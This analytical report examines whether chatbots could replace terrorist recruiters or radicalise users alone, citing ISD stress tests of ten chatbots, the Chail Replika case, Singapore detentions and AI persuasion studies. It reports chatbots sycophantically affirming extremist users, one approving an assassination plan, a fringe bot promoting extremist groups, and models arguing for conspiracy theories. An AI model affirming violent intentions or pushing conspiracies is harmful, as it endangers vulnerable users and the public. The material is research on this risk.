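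Jalloh eventually carried out an attack too. He left prison early after eight years and re-enrolled at Old Dominion University in Virginia. In March 2026 he walked into a classroom, asked whether the class was for military officer training and opened fire, killing the instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Shah, before the cadets stopped him. ABC News' *Virginia university didn't know of student's conviction before campus shooting, report says* (2026) mentions no recruiter or accomplice. Infiltration had broken up his plot with al-Sudani ten years earlier, but he didn't need a group to admit him to carry out this attack.

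The trust view is strongest for small secret groups whose members meet, train and share plans. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, expect chatbots to groom sympathisers in large numbers "with human recruiters only stepping in for final vetting". They present this as a great saving of labour, and it might be, but vetting may already be what limits recruitment to small secret groups. It limited IS less at its height, because IS held territory and could survive the occasional spy better than a cell in Riyadh could.

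Conversational AI could also change what groups ask of their supporters. The Saudi leaders seem to have treated independent attacks as a second choice for people they wanted to admit but could not vet. If talking to sympathisers becomes almost free while vetting remains slow and risky, more groups may settle for inciting sympathisers instead of admitting them as members.

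## The view that chatbots can radicalise people without any recruiter

A lonely or angry person can now get hours of patient attention from an ordinary commercial chatbot that no extremist helped set up. On this view, the argument over what limits recruiters is partly out of date, because how many people a group can befriend or vet matters less if its sympathisers can talk themselves further into extremism with such a chatbot.

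*The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, was an early statement of this view. It rates AI-generated propaganda a less likely threat than chatbots that accidentally accelerate a vulnerable person's radicalisation. It bases this on the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to believe that a program that converses with them has understanding and feelings, which is named after a 1960s MIT chatbot. Keeping AI out of terrorists' hands would not prevent this kind of radicalisation, because it can happen without a terrorist's involvement.

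### Instrument and environment

Michael Varga, who designs terrorism prevention training for US law enforcement, gives the fullest version of this view. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) distinguishes between AI as an instrument and AI as an environment. It is an instrument when an extremist deliberately uses it, for example to write propaganda or plan an attack, and that use stops if the police arrest him. It is an environment when the conversation itself affects a user's grievances and intentions without the user or the developer meaning it to. Varga calls the chatbot "a room someone walks into", which would still be there if every extremist recruiter were in prison.

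The same chatbot can be both a planning tool and a radicalising environment for the same person, so the distinction is hard to apply to real cases. Varga lists attacks from 2025 and 2026 and concedes that in several of them the chatbot mainly supplied information for planning. The clearest case on the list of a chatbot acting as an environment is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT kept track of the shooter's grievances over months and answered with sympathy, but no court has tested these claims yet.

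### Varga's five mechanisms

Varga proposes five ways in which ordinary chatbots could push people towards extremism. Most of them both rest on documented properties of AI and extend existing theories of radicalisation, although Varga says that some do the first and others the second.

Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with its user, has the best evidence. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. Research presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024 found that training can therefore reward agreement over accuracy. Most people with radical opinions never act on them, and Varga thinks this is partly because family and friends object. He infers that a chatbot that always agrees would weaken this restraint on violence. Family and friends could still object, however.

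Users also become emotionally attached to chatbots, as decades of research on how people treat computers would suggest. Varga calls this parasocial bonding, or one-sided attachment. He compares the chatbot to an intelligence officer who wins an informant's trust, finds his weaknesses and gradually isolates him. The comparison is an analogy, since Faisal steered Alex away from her local mosque, whereas a companion chatbot may isolate a user simply by taking up her evenings.

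Varga uses the term "incremental normalisation" for a gradual shift in what the user finds acceptable. An extreme remark that meets no objection in one conversation becomes the starting point for the next. He draws on the psychological idea that people who make a small commitment become more willing to make a larger one, but applying it to chatbots is his own inference.

Radicalisation through a chatbot is partly hidden because the chats are private. The police cannot read them as they would a public forum, although the company has a record. Varga goes further and argues that this kind of radicalisation gives almost no outward sign until very late. That claim holds only if the user keeps quiet everywhere else.

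Varga thinks the remaining mechanism, the perceived autonomy of beliefs, may matter most in practice. A chatbot gives users back their own language and reasoning, so they feel that they reached their conclusions unaided. Programmes that help people leave extremism often turn them against a manipulative leader or group, but these users would have nobody to blame. Varga offers no test of this idea. One difficulty with it is that if the chatbot mostly returned users' own views, they would be largely right to feel that they had reached them alone.

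Varga has a commercial interest in the problem, since his firm has developed a system for monitoring conversations between people and AI. He does acknowledge that the evidence is mainly case studies made after attacks, and he calls for research that follows people beforehand.

### How ten chatbots answered

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based organisation that studies extremism, has tested part of the argument experimentally, with a grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) examined "closed-loop conversations", long private exchanges with an AI in which no other person can object.

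The study covered ten systems: six general-purpose chatbots, three companion chatbots, and Arya, from Gab, a social network popular with far-right users. Arya was the only fringe chatbot, meaning one deliberately set up with few safeguards or with an extremist outlook.

ISD's analysts played users in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, acting out three phases of radicalisation for each subject. In the priming phase the user was curious or aggrieved but not yet an extremist. In the reinforcement phase he held extremist views, and in the behavioural escalation phase he wanted to act on them. Two analysts each held a separate ten-prompt conversation for every combination, for a total of 180 conversations and about 1,800 answers.

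Both analysts then scored every answer for risk from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant the chatbot engaged mildly with the topic without endorsing anything, and a 4 meant it clearly reinforced harmful beliefs.

| System | Type | Average risk | Answers scoring 4 or 5, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
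| Llama (Meta AI) | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

The nine mainstream systems mostly responded well. More than half of their answers challenged or redirected the user, and 54 of 1,620, or one in 30, scored 4 or 5. The companion systems gave a third of all the answers but 33 of the 54 that scored 4 or 5.

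Companions averaged 2.0 and general-purpose chatbots 1.5. The companions' answers were also shorter, averaging 61 words against 393, and often ended with a friendly question. Nearly half of Nomi's answers and more than two-fifths of Replika's accepted what the user said without challenge. Four of the general-purpose chatbots did this in 3% to 7% of their answers, but Gemini did it in 24%. Some answers were merely odd, as when Replika responded to a remark about the war in Gaza by thanking the user for a pair of jeans.

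Arya actively encouraged the user in about three-quarters of its answers. It often added antisemitic or xenophobic claims that the analyst had not raised, and promoted White Christian nationalism whatever the subject. Its average score was slightly higher in the priming phase (4.3), when the user was only curious, than later on.

Dukić and colleagues report that no system encouraged violence and that even Arya argued strongly for legal means. This seems at odds with the 29 answers, 26 of them Arya's, that they classed as encouraging users to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups. The most common harm was milder: 121 of the 216 answers that scored 4 or 5 confirmed or introduced a conspiracy theory. Fifty-four answers also pointed the user towards fringe or extremist groups or encouraged him to start one, and 45 of those were Arya's.

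The systems were no more careful with users who wanted to act. Average risk for the mainstream systems was 1.8 in the priming phase, 1.6 in reinforcement and 1.7 in behavioural escalation. Risk also differed little between the three kinds of hate.

Excluding Arya, the average risk score rose from 1.6 for the first answer to 2.1 for the tenth, which Dukić and colleagues still class as low risk. Answers scoring 4 or 5 became more common from about the fourth prompt. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points and Replika's by 0.8, together accounting for roughly half of the overall increase. Claude's score did not rise, and the researchers found that Claude was the only system that consistently calmed conversations down.

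The length of the conversations may not explain the whole rise. Analysts began with two fixed prompts and then followed a script, but they could depart from it to press a system where it had begun to accept hateful claims, so later prompts were sometimes harder tests than earlier ones. The analysts had also set up the companions as edgy, judgement-free friends, which only some real users would do.

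The study's main limit is that the analysts were role-playing, so the scores measure what the chatbots wrote, not whether anyone's beliefs would have changed. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such exchanges with real-world action. Ten prompts is also a very short conversation for someone who talks to a companion every evening.

*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* describes a smaller test with the same limits. In September 2025 a researcher put 630 prompts to companions on one commercial platform, playing seven types of aggrieved user. In about 28% of the runs, the user got as far as stating a violent intention without the companion actively discouraging them. The companions usually pushed back against far-right users and incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships), but were much more accommodating towards a user who wanted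 to hasten society's collapse. The user's ideology made a large difference here, whereas in the ISD tests the choice of system mattered far more than the kind of hate. But the researcher ran each combination only three times, and the results varied widely.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

Jaswant Singh Chail, the main case in Hall's report, was 19 when he took a crossbow to Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He told police he wanted revenge for the Jallianwala Bagh massacre of 1919, in which British colonial forces killed Indians. In the weeks before, he had exchanged over 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a girlfriend he had created on the companion app Replika.

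ICCT quotes some of Chail's exchanges with the chatbot Sarai. Chail told it that he was a "Sikh assassin" and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise". Days before the attack, he asked whether it really thought he could do it, and it said he could. It also said that it still loved him although he was an assassin.

Dukić and colleagues believe that this affirmation helped turn a private fantasy into a conviction that the killing would be moral. They add that Chail came to see the chatbot as a conscious, angelic being. The messages support a narrower claim. Chail introduced the target and the idea of himself as an assassin, and nothing in the quoted messages suggests that Sarai supplied his grievance about 1919. Sarai's replies gave him approval, and then reassurance when he seems to have been unsure of himself.

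Approval of this kind can matter. Junaid Hussain, the IS planner in Raqqa, gave similar approval when a New Yorker asked him whether a suicide attack was religiously permissible. A friend who read Chail's question would probably have objected or called the police. The messages don't establish whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot's answers, but his case still best fits the idea of a chatbot as an environment.

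### Teenagers in Singapore

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Risk of self-radicalisation among vulnerable individuals* (2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, says that chatbots can speed up radicalisation by affirming a person's radical beliefs. It mentions two 17-year-olds whom the government had detained. One used a chatbot to generate a pledge of allegiance to IS and a manifesto for his attack. The other, a far-right extremist, used a chatbot to look for information about weapons.

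Earlier official statements on these two cases show where the beliefs came from. According to *Issuance of Order of Detention under the Internal Security Act* (2024), from Singapore's Internal Security Department, the first youth came across radical preachers online in August 2023. He joined online groups that followed IS and was a firm supporter by January 2024. He pledged allegiance in May, and the chatbot wrote down a commitment he had already made.

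According to the department's *Issuance of Orders under Internal Security Act (ISA)* (2025), the second youth's radicalisation began in 2022 with anti-Muslim and far-right material online. By early 2024 he was thinking of imitating the gunman who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Both teenagers used chatbots as instruments in Varga's sense. The ministry's warning about affirmation may be right, but its two examples don't illustrate it.

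The same 2025 statement describes a more unusual case. A 15-year-old girl found IS propaganda in June 2023 and supported the group within weeks. She wanted to marry an IS fighter and learned that she had to pledge allegiance first, so in July she made her pledge to an "ISIS chatbot" and from then on regarded herself as a member. The government did not detain her but gave her a restriction order, which limits travel and internet use. The chatbot took the place of a person in the pledge that normally marks joining, but propaganda had already convinced her.

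Family members of all three teenagers also saw some sign of what was happening. The first youth's parents advised him against the preachers' videos, the second's father showed him news reports about other extremists, and the girl's mother told her to stop looking at IS material. None of these relatives went to the authorities. The parents' objections failed, but the teenagers were not interacting only with a machine.

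Other cases also cast doubt on the claim that such radicalisation is invisible. In July 2026, Singapore's Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Orders of Detention under the Internal Security Act (ISA)* (2026) announced the detention of three more boys and young men, aged 14, 15 and 19. It attributed their radicalisation to propaganda, online groups and, for the youngest, violent games, and did not list chatbots as a cause. Acquaintances reported the 19-year-old, and someone at school reported the 14-year-old.

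### Whether the chatbot made a difference

Radicalisation without a recruiter is older than chatbots. By April 2025, Singapore's Internal Security Department had dealt with 17 people aged 20 or under since 2015, and it considered all of them self-radicalised online. One was a 16-year-old whom it detained in December 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Years earlier, Anwar al-Awlaki's videos had influenced people he never met. For chatbots to make this kind of radicalisation more likely, they would have to add something to what propaganda and online groups could already do.

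In Chail's case and the Singapore cases, the extremist ideas seem to have come before the chatbot, or at least from somewhere else. This weakens the claim that chatbots create extremists more than it weakens the claim that they help extremists act, which is closer to Varga's argument. If a person's friends would normally talk him out of violence, a chatbot that agrees with him could matter a great deal even if it taught him nothing.

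A chatbot that only agrees also lacks a recruiter's organisation and has no instructions to pass on. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* likewise says that the companion "has no agenda". Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, an IS planner, wanted Emanuel Lutchman to carry out a particular attack and promised him something in return, whereas Sarai had nothing to ask of Chail. Arya is a partial exception because it raises extremist ideas unprompted and refers users to groups, although it doesn't work for any of them.

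Case studies are a poor way to measure how much chatbots add to the risk of an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people with extremist sympathies talk to chatbots and 100 of them would commit an attack anyway. If the chatbots' agreeable answers raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 110 attackers. Investigators would find chatbot conversations on all 110 attackers' phones but have no easy way to identify the ten who would not otherwise have attacked. Researchers would need to compare people with similar views who did and did not confide in a chatbot, preferably before any of them acted.

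### Harm without a new member

If chatbots can radicalise people without a recruiter, an extremist group spends no time or money on them. The user supplies the time, and the company that runs the chatbot pays for the computing and may charge the user a subscription. Alex's online friends spent at least two thousand hours on her. A companion chatbot could have talked to her for as long without anyone in IS knowing she existed. The number of people harmed would depend on how many vulnerable users there are and how the chatbots answer them, and killing or arresting recruiters would not reduce it.

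An extremist group gains much less from an attacker radicalised without a recruiter than from one it recruited. It can't choose the target or the date, and the attacker may not share its cause. Chail acted for no organisation. IS would have gained some publicity from the first Singapore youth, who planned to attack in its name, even though it hadn't used a recruiter to persuade him.

When a chatbot radicalises someone, the extremist group does not gain a member. One girl who pledged herself to a chatbot believed that she belonged to IS, but the chatbot could not get her to Syria or find her a husband. She turned to people for these, and had at least eight short online romances with IS supporters abroad, including an alleged fighter. Once she wanted practical help, somebody had to spend time on her.

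Chatbots could still help groups indirectly by sending them people who are already convinced. Hegghammer argues that terrorist recruiters distrust anyone who needs much persuading, so they would have one reason to welcome such candidates. But the group would have to vet each of them, because an informant could also claim that a chatbot had radicalised him.

Companions might even leave extremist groups with fewer recruits. In the September 2025 test, one of the platform's three companion personalities tended to steer users away from ideology and towards emotional dependence on itself. Loneliness draws some people to extremist groups, and a person who gets enough company from an app may never look for one. Neither test involved real users, so they don't show which effect is larger.

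## How far personal contact explains who joins

Conversational AI will produce more recruits only if conversation helps to recruit people. The view that recruiters are scarce assumes that their attention persuades people whom propaganda alone would not. The trust view assumes that groups take in people whom their members already know. The view that chatbots can radicalise people on their own assumes that a chatbot's company can have some of the same influence as a person's.

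Most of the evidence comes from databases of people who plotted attacks or went to prison. Researchers built these databases to compare online with offline radicalisation. This is slightly different from asking how much personal contact matters, because someone who radicalises online may have spent months talking to a recruiter there.

### Attackers in eight Western countries

Hamid and Ariza (2022), in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, studied 439 people involved in 245 jihadist attacks and plots in the United States, Australia and six European countries between January 2014 and January 2021. Of the 245, 93 went ahead. Hamid and Ariza used court papers, press reports and 40 interviews with investigators, lawyers, relatives and others to judge where each person had mainly radicalised.

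Of the perpetrators, 54% fell into the "mostly offline" category, meaning that relatives, friends, recruiters or like-minded people had influenced them in person. Another 18% were "mostly online", meaning that they had contact with like-minded people or guidance from a recruiter on apps such as Telegram. Only eight people, or 2%, had radicalised through online propaganda with no known contact of any kind. The remaining 26% either had important ties in both settings or had unclear histories.

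The 2% figure is the most direct evidence on whether contact matters more than propaganda. It is probably too low, because Hamid and Ariza used that label only when the authorities had publicly described someone that way, and some of the unclear cases may belong in that group. But at least 72% of the perpetrators had known contact with people who shared their views. Much of that contact was with friends and brothers, and the figures do not show how many perpetrators had dealt with a recruiter.

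People who radicalised offline were also more dangerous: 29% completed their attacks, compared with 12% of those who radicalised online. The offline group killed 370 people and the online group killed seven, but the offline group was three times as large, and a few very big attacks, such as those in Paris in 2015, account for much of its death toll. Hamid and Ariza suggest that online activity attracts police attention, and several people in the online group were caught after unknowingly asking an informant or undercover agent for help. But the police were more likely to know about the offline group beforehand, so the offline group being better hidden can't be the whole explanation.

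In the database, 38% of minors radicalised online, compared with 15% of adults. Most minors still radicalised offline or in both settings, and a family member had recruited half of those who radicalised offline. These figures stop in January 2021, before chatbots were in general use. Later cases show that radicalisation can be quick. A girl in Singapore, for example, supported IS within weeks of finding its propaganda. However, these cases don't show whether radicalisation has become quicker.

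Hamid and Ariza also cite a US study that found a much higher online share, 52% of 226 people who had planned or carried out attacks. They couldn't explain the gap, but the US study included far-right, far-left and single-issue extremists as well as jihadists.

### Supporters of IS in the United States

Joe Whittaker's *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* deals more directly with who joins. Its 231 cases include people who only helped others, but nearly half had traveled to join IS or tried to. The internet played a part in 92% of cases, and more than four-fifths of the people had talked to other supporters online. But online contact was rarely their only contact. The odds of belonging to an offline network were about seven times as high for people in an online network as for those who were not.

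Supporters with an online network succeeded less often, whether they aimed to attack or to reach IS territory. Their odds of success were about a third of other supporters'. Whittaker's method may exaggerate this difference. He counted a behaviour as absent if no source mentioned it, and the richest sources are court files, which exist mainly for people who were caught. Someone who reached Syria undetected after months of private messages could therefore count as having had no online contact. He also counted undercover agents as contacts, because he was recording whom supporters believed they were talking to.

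Whittaker and his co-author Chamin Herath then sorted the same 231 people by their behaviour. *Online Radicalisation* (Whittaker, 2021) describes the four typical pathways they found.

| Pathway | Contact online | Contact offline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Heavy | Heavy | David Wright, who plotted a murder with two associates he knew in person and also wrote to Junaid Hussain |
| Encouraged | Heavy | Little | Zulfi Hoxha, who received advice and money online for his journey to Syria |
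| Isolated | Little | Little | Bernard Augustine, who tried to join IS in Libya with little or no known help |
| Enclosed | Some | Heavy | A circle of friends and relatives in Minnesota who planned their travel face to face |

Bots that replaced online contacts could matter most for people on the encouraged pathway, though even these people usually had some offline contact. Whittaker and Herath found only five possible cases of purely online radicalisation among the 231 and couldn't confirm any of them. The isolated pathway is harder for the labour view to explain, since Augustine apparently needed nobody's attention to decide to go.

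### People convicted in England and Wales

Prison and probation records show in more detail how people became extremists. In *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) analysed assessments of 437 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales. Psychologists and probation officers wrote the assessments, usually after interviewing the offender. The sample included jihadists, far-right extremists, animal rights activists and others.

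The same researchers' earlier paper, *Online radicalisation* by Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, covered 235 people assessed up to 2017. Of these, 12% had radicalised mainly online, 40% mainly offline and 48% through both. In the larger study, the online route was the most common one among people sentenced between 2019 and 2021. That group had only 64 people, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change the pandemic had caused.

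Among the 137 people in the sample who had carried out or prepared an attack, those who radicalised online were again the least successful. In that group, 18% completed their plots, compared with 22% of people with both online and offline influences and 58% of those who radicalised offline. Police or security services had stopped every failed plot in the online group.

The gap is less impressive than it looks, partly because only about 17 of the attackers had radicalised online, so 18% means about three people. The offline group's plots were also often easier to carry out. Roughly one in eight involved vandalism or criminal damage and 15% involved unarmed assault, whereas the online group planned to use explosives, blades or vehicles.

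The assessors also rated each person's commitment, willingness to cause harm and ability to cause it at the time of the offence. People who radicalised online scored lowest on all three. Those with both influences were the most committed and willing, and those who radicalised offline were the most able. Kenyon and colleagues think that offline contacts strengthen a person's resolve and supply skills and connections. But they also suggest that people who radicalise online may simply be caught sooner by the police, after they share illegal material and before they meet anyone. More than half of the online group committed their offence entirely online.

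### Exposure to propaganda

*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) combined the results of 53 studies, most of them surveys. It separated passive exposure to extremist content, such as coming across a video, from active exposure, such as seeking the content out or engaging with it. The table gives the average correlation of each with extremist beliefs and with involvement in violence, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty around each estimate.

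| Exposure to extremist content online | Extremist beliefs | Involvement in violence |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Active | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |

Active exposure has a slightly stronger link with violence, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference may not be real. A correlation of 0.24 is modest, with exposure accounting for about 6% of the variation in beliefs (0.24 squared). Simply spending time online or watching television had almost no relationship with extremist beliefs.

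This is a poor test of whether a recruiter adds anything. A person can count as "active" by searching for an IS magazine without communicating with anyone, so neither row measures personal contact. Wolfowicz and colleagues' closest comparison comes from wider research on violence and delinquency, in which having deviant associates generally matters much more than media exposure.

A pooled analysis of four experimental studies found an effect of exposure so small that it could be zero. Only one of the four showed people an extremist video, about six minutes of IS propaganda. The rest used news stories, political messages or film clips. One short viewing is also very different from months of viewing, so the experiments don't show that propaganda is harmless.

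### Whether contact creates readiness or follows it

Almost all the surveys in the review questioned people only once, so they can't show whether exposure came before the beliefs. An extremist video may change someone's opinions, or someone with extremist opinions may go looking for the video. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that both can happen, each reinforcing the other.

It is hard to tell how much personal contact causes people to join, because recruiters don't choose people at random. In an invented example, 1,000 people follow a group's videos. A hundred are eager to act, and 20 of these will do so whatever happens. The other 900 are curious but will not act. Recruiters write to 80 of the eager and 80 of the curious, and the messages have no effect on anyone. Of the 160 people contacted, 16 will act, or 10%. Of the 840 not contacted, four will act, or less than 0.5%. Comparing the two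 groups would wrongly suggest that contact makes people about 20 times as likely to act.

Recruits also select themselves. Emanuel Lutchman and Alex both approached IS supporters before any recruiter had paid them attention. Friendships between recruits are also weak evidence that contact matters, since people tend to befriend those who share their views. Siblings are somewhat better evidence, because people don't choose them, but siblings also share an upbringing and a neighbourhood.

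Contact can still change what a willing person does. Junaid Hussain, for example, helped persuade an Ohio supporter to attack at home instead of travelling to Syria. Several of the eight US plots and attacks involving IS's virtual entrepreneurs could be similar cases.

A better test would compare equally interested people who did and did not hear from a recruiter. The deaths of IS's online planners nearly made this possible, but the group was also losing territory in those years, which confounded the comparison. Researchers can't ethically assign people to real recruiters at random, and while they can do this with AI conversations on less dangerous subjects, those experiments measure opinions rather than whether anyone joins.

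### The people who are missing from the data

In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues begin by asking why most people in the same conditions as an extremist don't radicalise, and why most who do never turn to violence. Studies of convicted people can't answer either question because they include only people who did both.

Indian officials believed that one IS planner was in touch with over 800 people. If eight of them were later convicted, a researcher working from court files would find that he had contacted all eight, and contact would look decisive. But 99% of the people he wrote to would have done nothing that brought them to court, and their conversations would not appear in any database unless the police had seized his phone.

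The databases also leave out sympathisers whom no recruiter contacted, so they can't show whether contact is more common among extremists than among people with similar views. Whittaker's 92% also lacks a comparison group, as he acknowledges. About nine in ten American adults use the internet, so one would expect a similar figure even if the internet had no influence on terrorism.

Hamid and Ariza include only people linked to attacks, so someone who joined IS but never plotted an attack would not appear in their data. The English and Welsh records leave out attackers who died and offenders who escaped arrest. Leaving out these two groups probably makes attackers look less successful than they were.

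### What a bot could replace

The evidence supports a limited version of the premise. Most jihadists who plotted violence in the West had been in contact with people who shared their views, and few are known to have reached that point through propaganda alone. The evidence doesn't show how many would have become involved without that contact, and it can't separate the effect of a recruiter from that of a friend. The labour view depends on there being people who would have joined if a recruiter had had time for them, and no dataset here identifies them. Many of those 800 contacts may have been people no one could have persuaded.

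A bot could most plausibly replace the sympathetic stranger online, who supplies company, answers and approval. In Hamid and Ariza's data, such strangers matter mainly to the 18% who radicalised online and to some of those with both online and offline influences. Their importance may be growing, judging by the people sentenced in England and Wales from 2019 to 2021 and by the minors. A bot might also strengthen the commitment of someone who already has extremist friends, since people with both kinds of influence scored highest on commitment.

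Ties between friends and relatives are much harder for a bot to replace. Of the perpetrators with radicalised friends, 87% plotted or attacked in a group, as did 74% of those with radicalised relatives. A bot can't take part in a group attack, and it lacks the years of shared life that let brothers trust each other without vetting. Where people live also seems to matter. Brussels has 17% of Belgium's population but produced 45% of its foreign fighters, most of them from a few neighbourhoods. If most had been recruited by online material or strangers online, they should have come from all over the country, although differences in poverty and discrimination between districts may also explain some of the clustering.

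Face-to-face contact can also be less visible to the police, since two brothers talking at home leave no messages for investigators to find. A conversation with a bot creates a record somewhere, so people recruited by bots might resemble those who radicalised online, who were less able to act and whose plots failed more often.

Conversational AI could make up for this lower success rate by helping groups recruit more people. By Hamid and Ariza's figures, about two and a half plotters who radicalised online complete as many attacks as one who radicalised offline. If those rates held, a group that could recruit ten times as many people online would see more completed attacks. But most of the additional recruits would fail, and each would give the police another chance to find the group's accounts.

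## Whether an AI can win trust and change beliefs

A bot could replace the sympathetic stranger who recruits people online only if it could win their trust and change their beliefs, perhaps while hiding that it is a machine. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly on volunteers and with topics much milder than extremism. They have good evidence that a chatbot can change opinions for a while, but much less evidence about trust and actions that require sacrifice.

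### Arguments about politics

In most persuasion experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and rate their agreement again. The effect is the average change in points, compared with the change among people who had no such conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model moved opinion by nearly 12 points. In a follow-up with another model, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

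Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI instead of having a conversation. The message moved them by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. This is the closest experimental comparison between broadcast propaganda and one-to-one contact. Conversation was clearly more persuasive, but a group could get roughly two-thirds of the effect by publishing the same text to everyone.

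Personalizing the model's messages added even less, raising the effect by about 0.4 points on average. In some versions the model received the participant's opinion and reasons, and in others it also used details such as age and party. Alistair Millar describes IS recruiters exploiting each man's weaknesses, which suggests that personal knowledge matters a great deal. These experiments didn't test what happens when a recruiter learns much more than age and party over six months of private messages, and perhaps uses it to give comfort.

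Extremists might not need a leading company's model. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model from 2024. But the training used tens of thousands of experimental conversations in which the researchers had measured how much each person's views changed, and an extremist group would have no such records.

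Firm opinions seem harder to move. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues around three national elections. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved towards that candidate by at most about four points on average, and few changed how they planned to vote. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about ten points. Americans probably had more settled views of their two famous candidates, and most people's rejection of terrorism is presumably firmer still. According to Nature Asia's press release on the research, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

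### Chatbots against skilled people

If recruiters are scarce, a chatbot only has to be about as persuasive as the person it replaces.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI systems and expert humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The AI systems included models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the best human performance and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

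| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of a persuasion contest among ordinary people | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |

The AI's lead came largely from speed. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, it did only as well as they did. A bot posing as a friend in a private chat would probably lose this lead, because sending 300 words within a second would arouse suspicion. But it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and most extremist groups don't have recruiters that skilled.

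All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as the friends and brothers who recruited many of the jihadists in Hamid and Ariza's data.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But a recruiter would keep talking to someone after the first conversation, as Alex's friends did every day, and these experiments don't show whether the effects of daily conversations would add up or only fade more slowly.

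### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist ideology than tax or housing policy is, and they were the most common harmful content in the ISD chatbot tests.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, average belief started at 55 out of 100. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects in both directions.

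The fourth experiment used four newer models with their makers' default settings. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

In the first experiment, the researchers then corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and belief fell to about six points below where it had started. But participants got this correction minutes after the false claims, before the new belief could settle or they could tell friends about it. Isolating recruits, as Faisal did when he steered Alex away from her local mosque, keeps this kind of correction from reaching them.

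Changing a belief about an event may not change attitudes to violence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories in the days after the shootings of Donald Trump in 2024 and the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Belief fell by about seven points in both experiments, which had 472 and 1,042 participants. The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence and found no effect. But average support was only about 12 out of 100 even among people who had talked about something else, so it had little room to fall. The result doesn't show whether a chatbot arguing for the conspiracy theories could raise it.

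### What a shift of ten points means

A ten-point change has very different consequences depending on where a person starts. Someone who rates "violence for this cause is justified" at 5 out of 100 and moves to 15 still rejects it, and will probably never act on the belief. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has gone from mild disagreement to mild agreement, and may be willing to hear more. A person already at 90 can move up very little. The important questions for him are whether he has the nerve, whether he thinks his religion allows violence, and whether he knows anyone who could help, and an opinion scale measures none of these.

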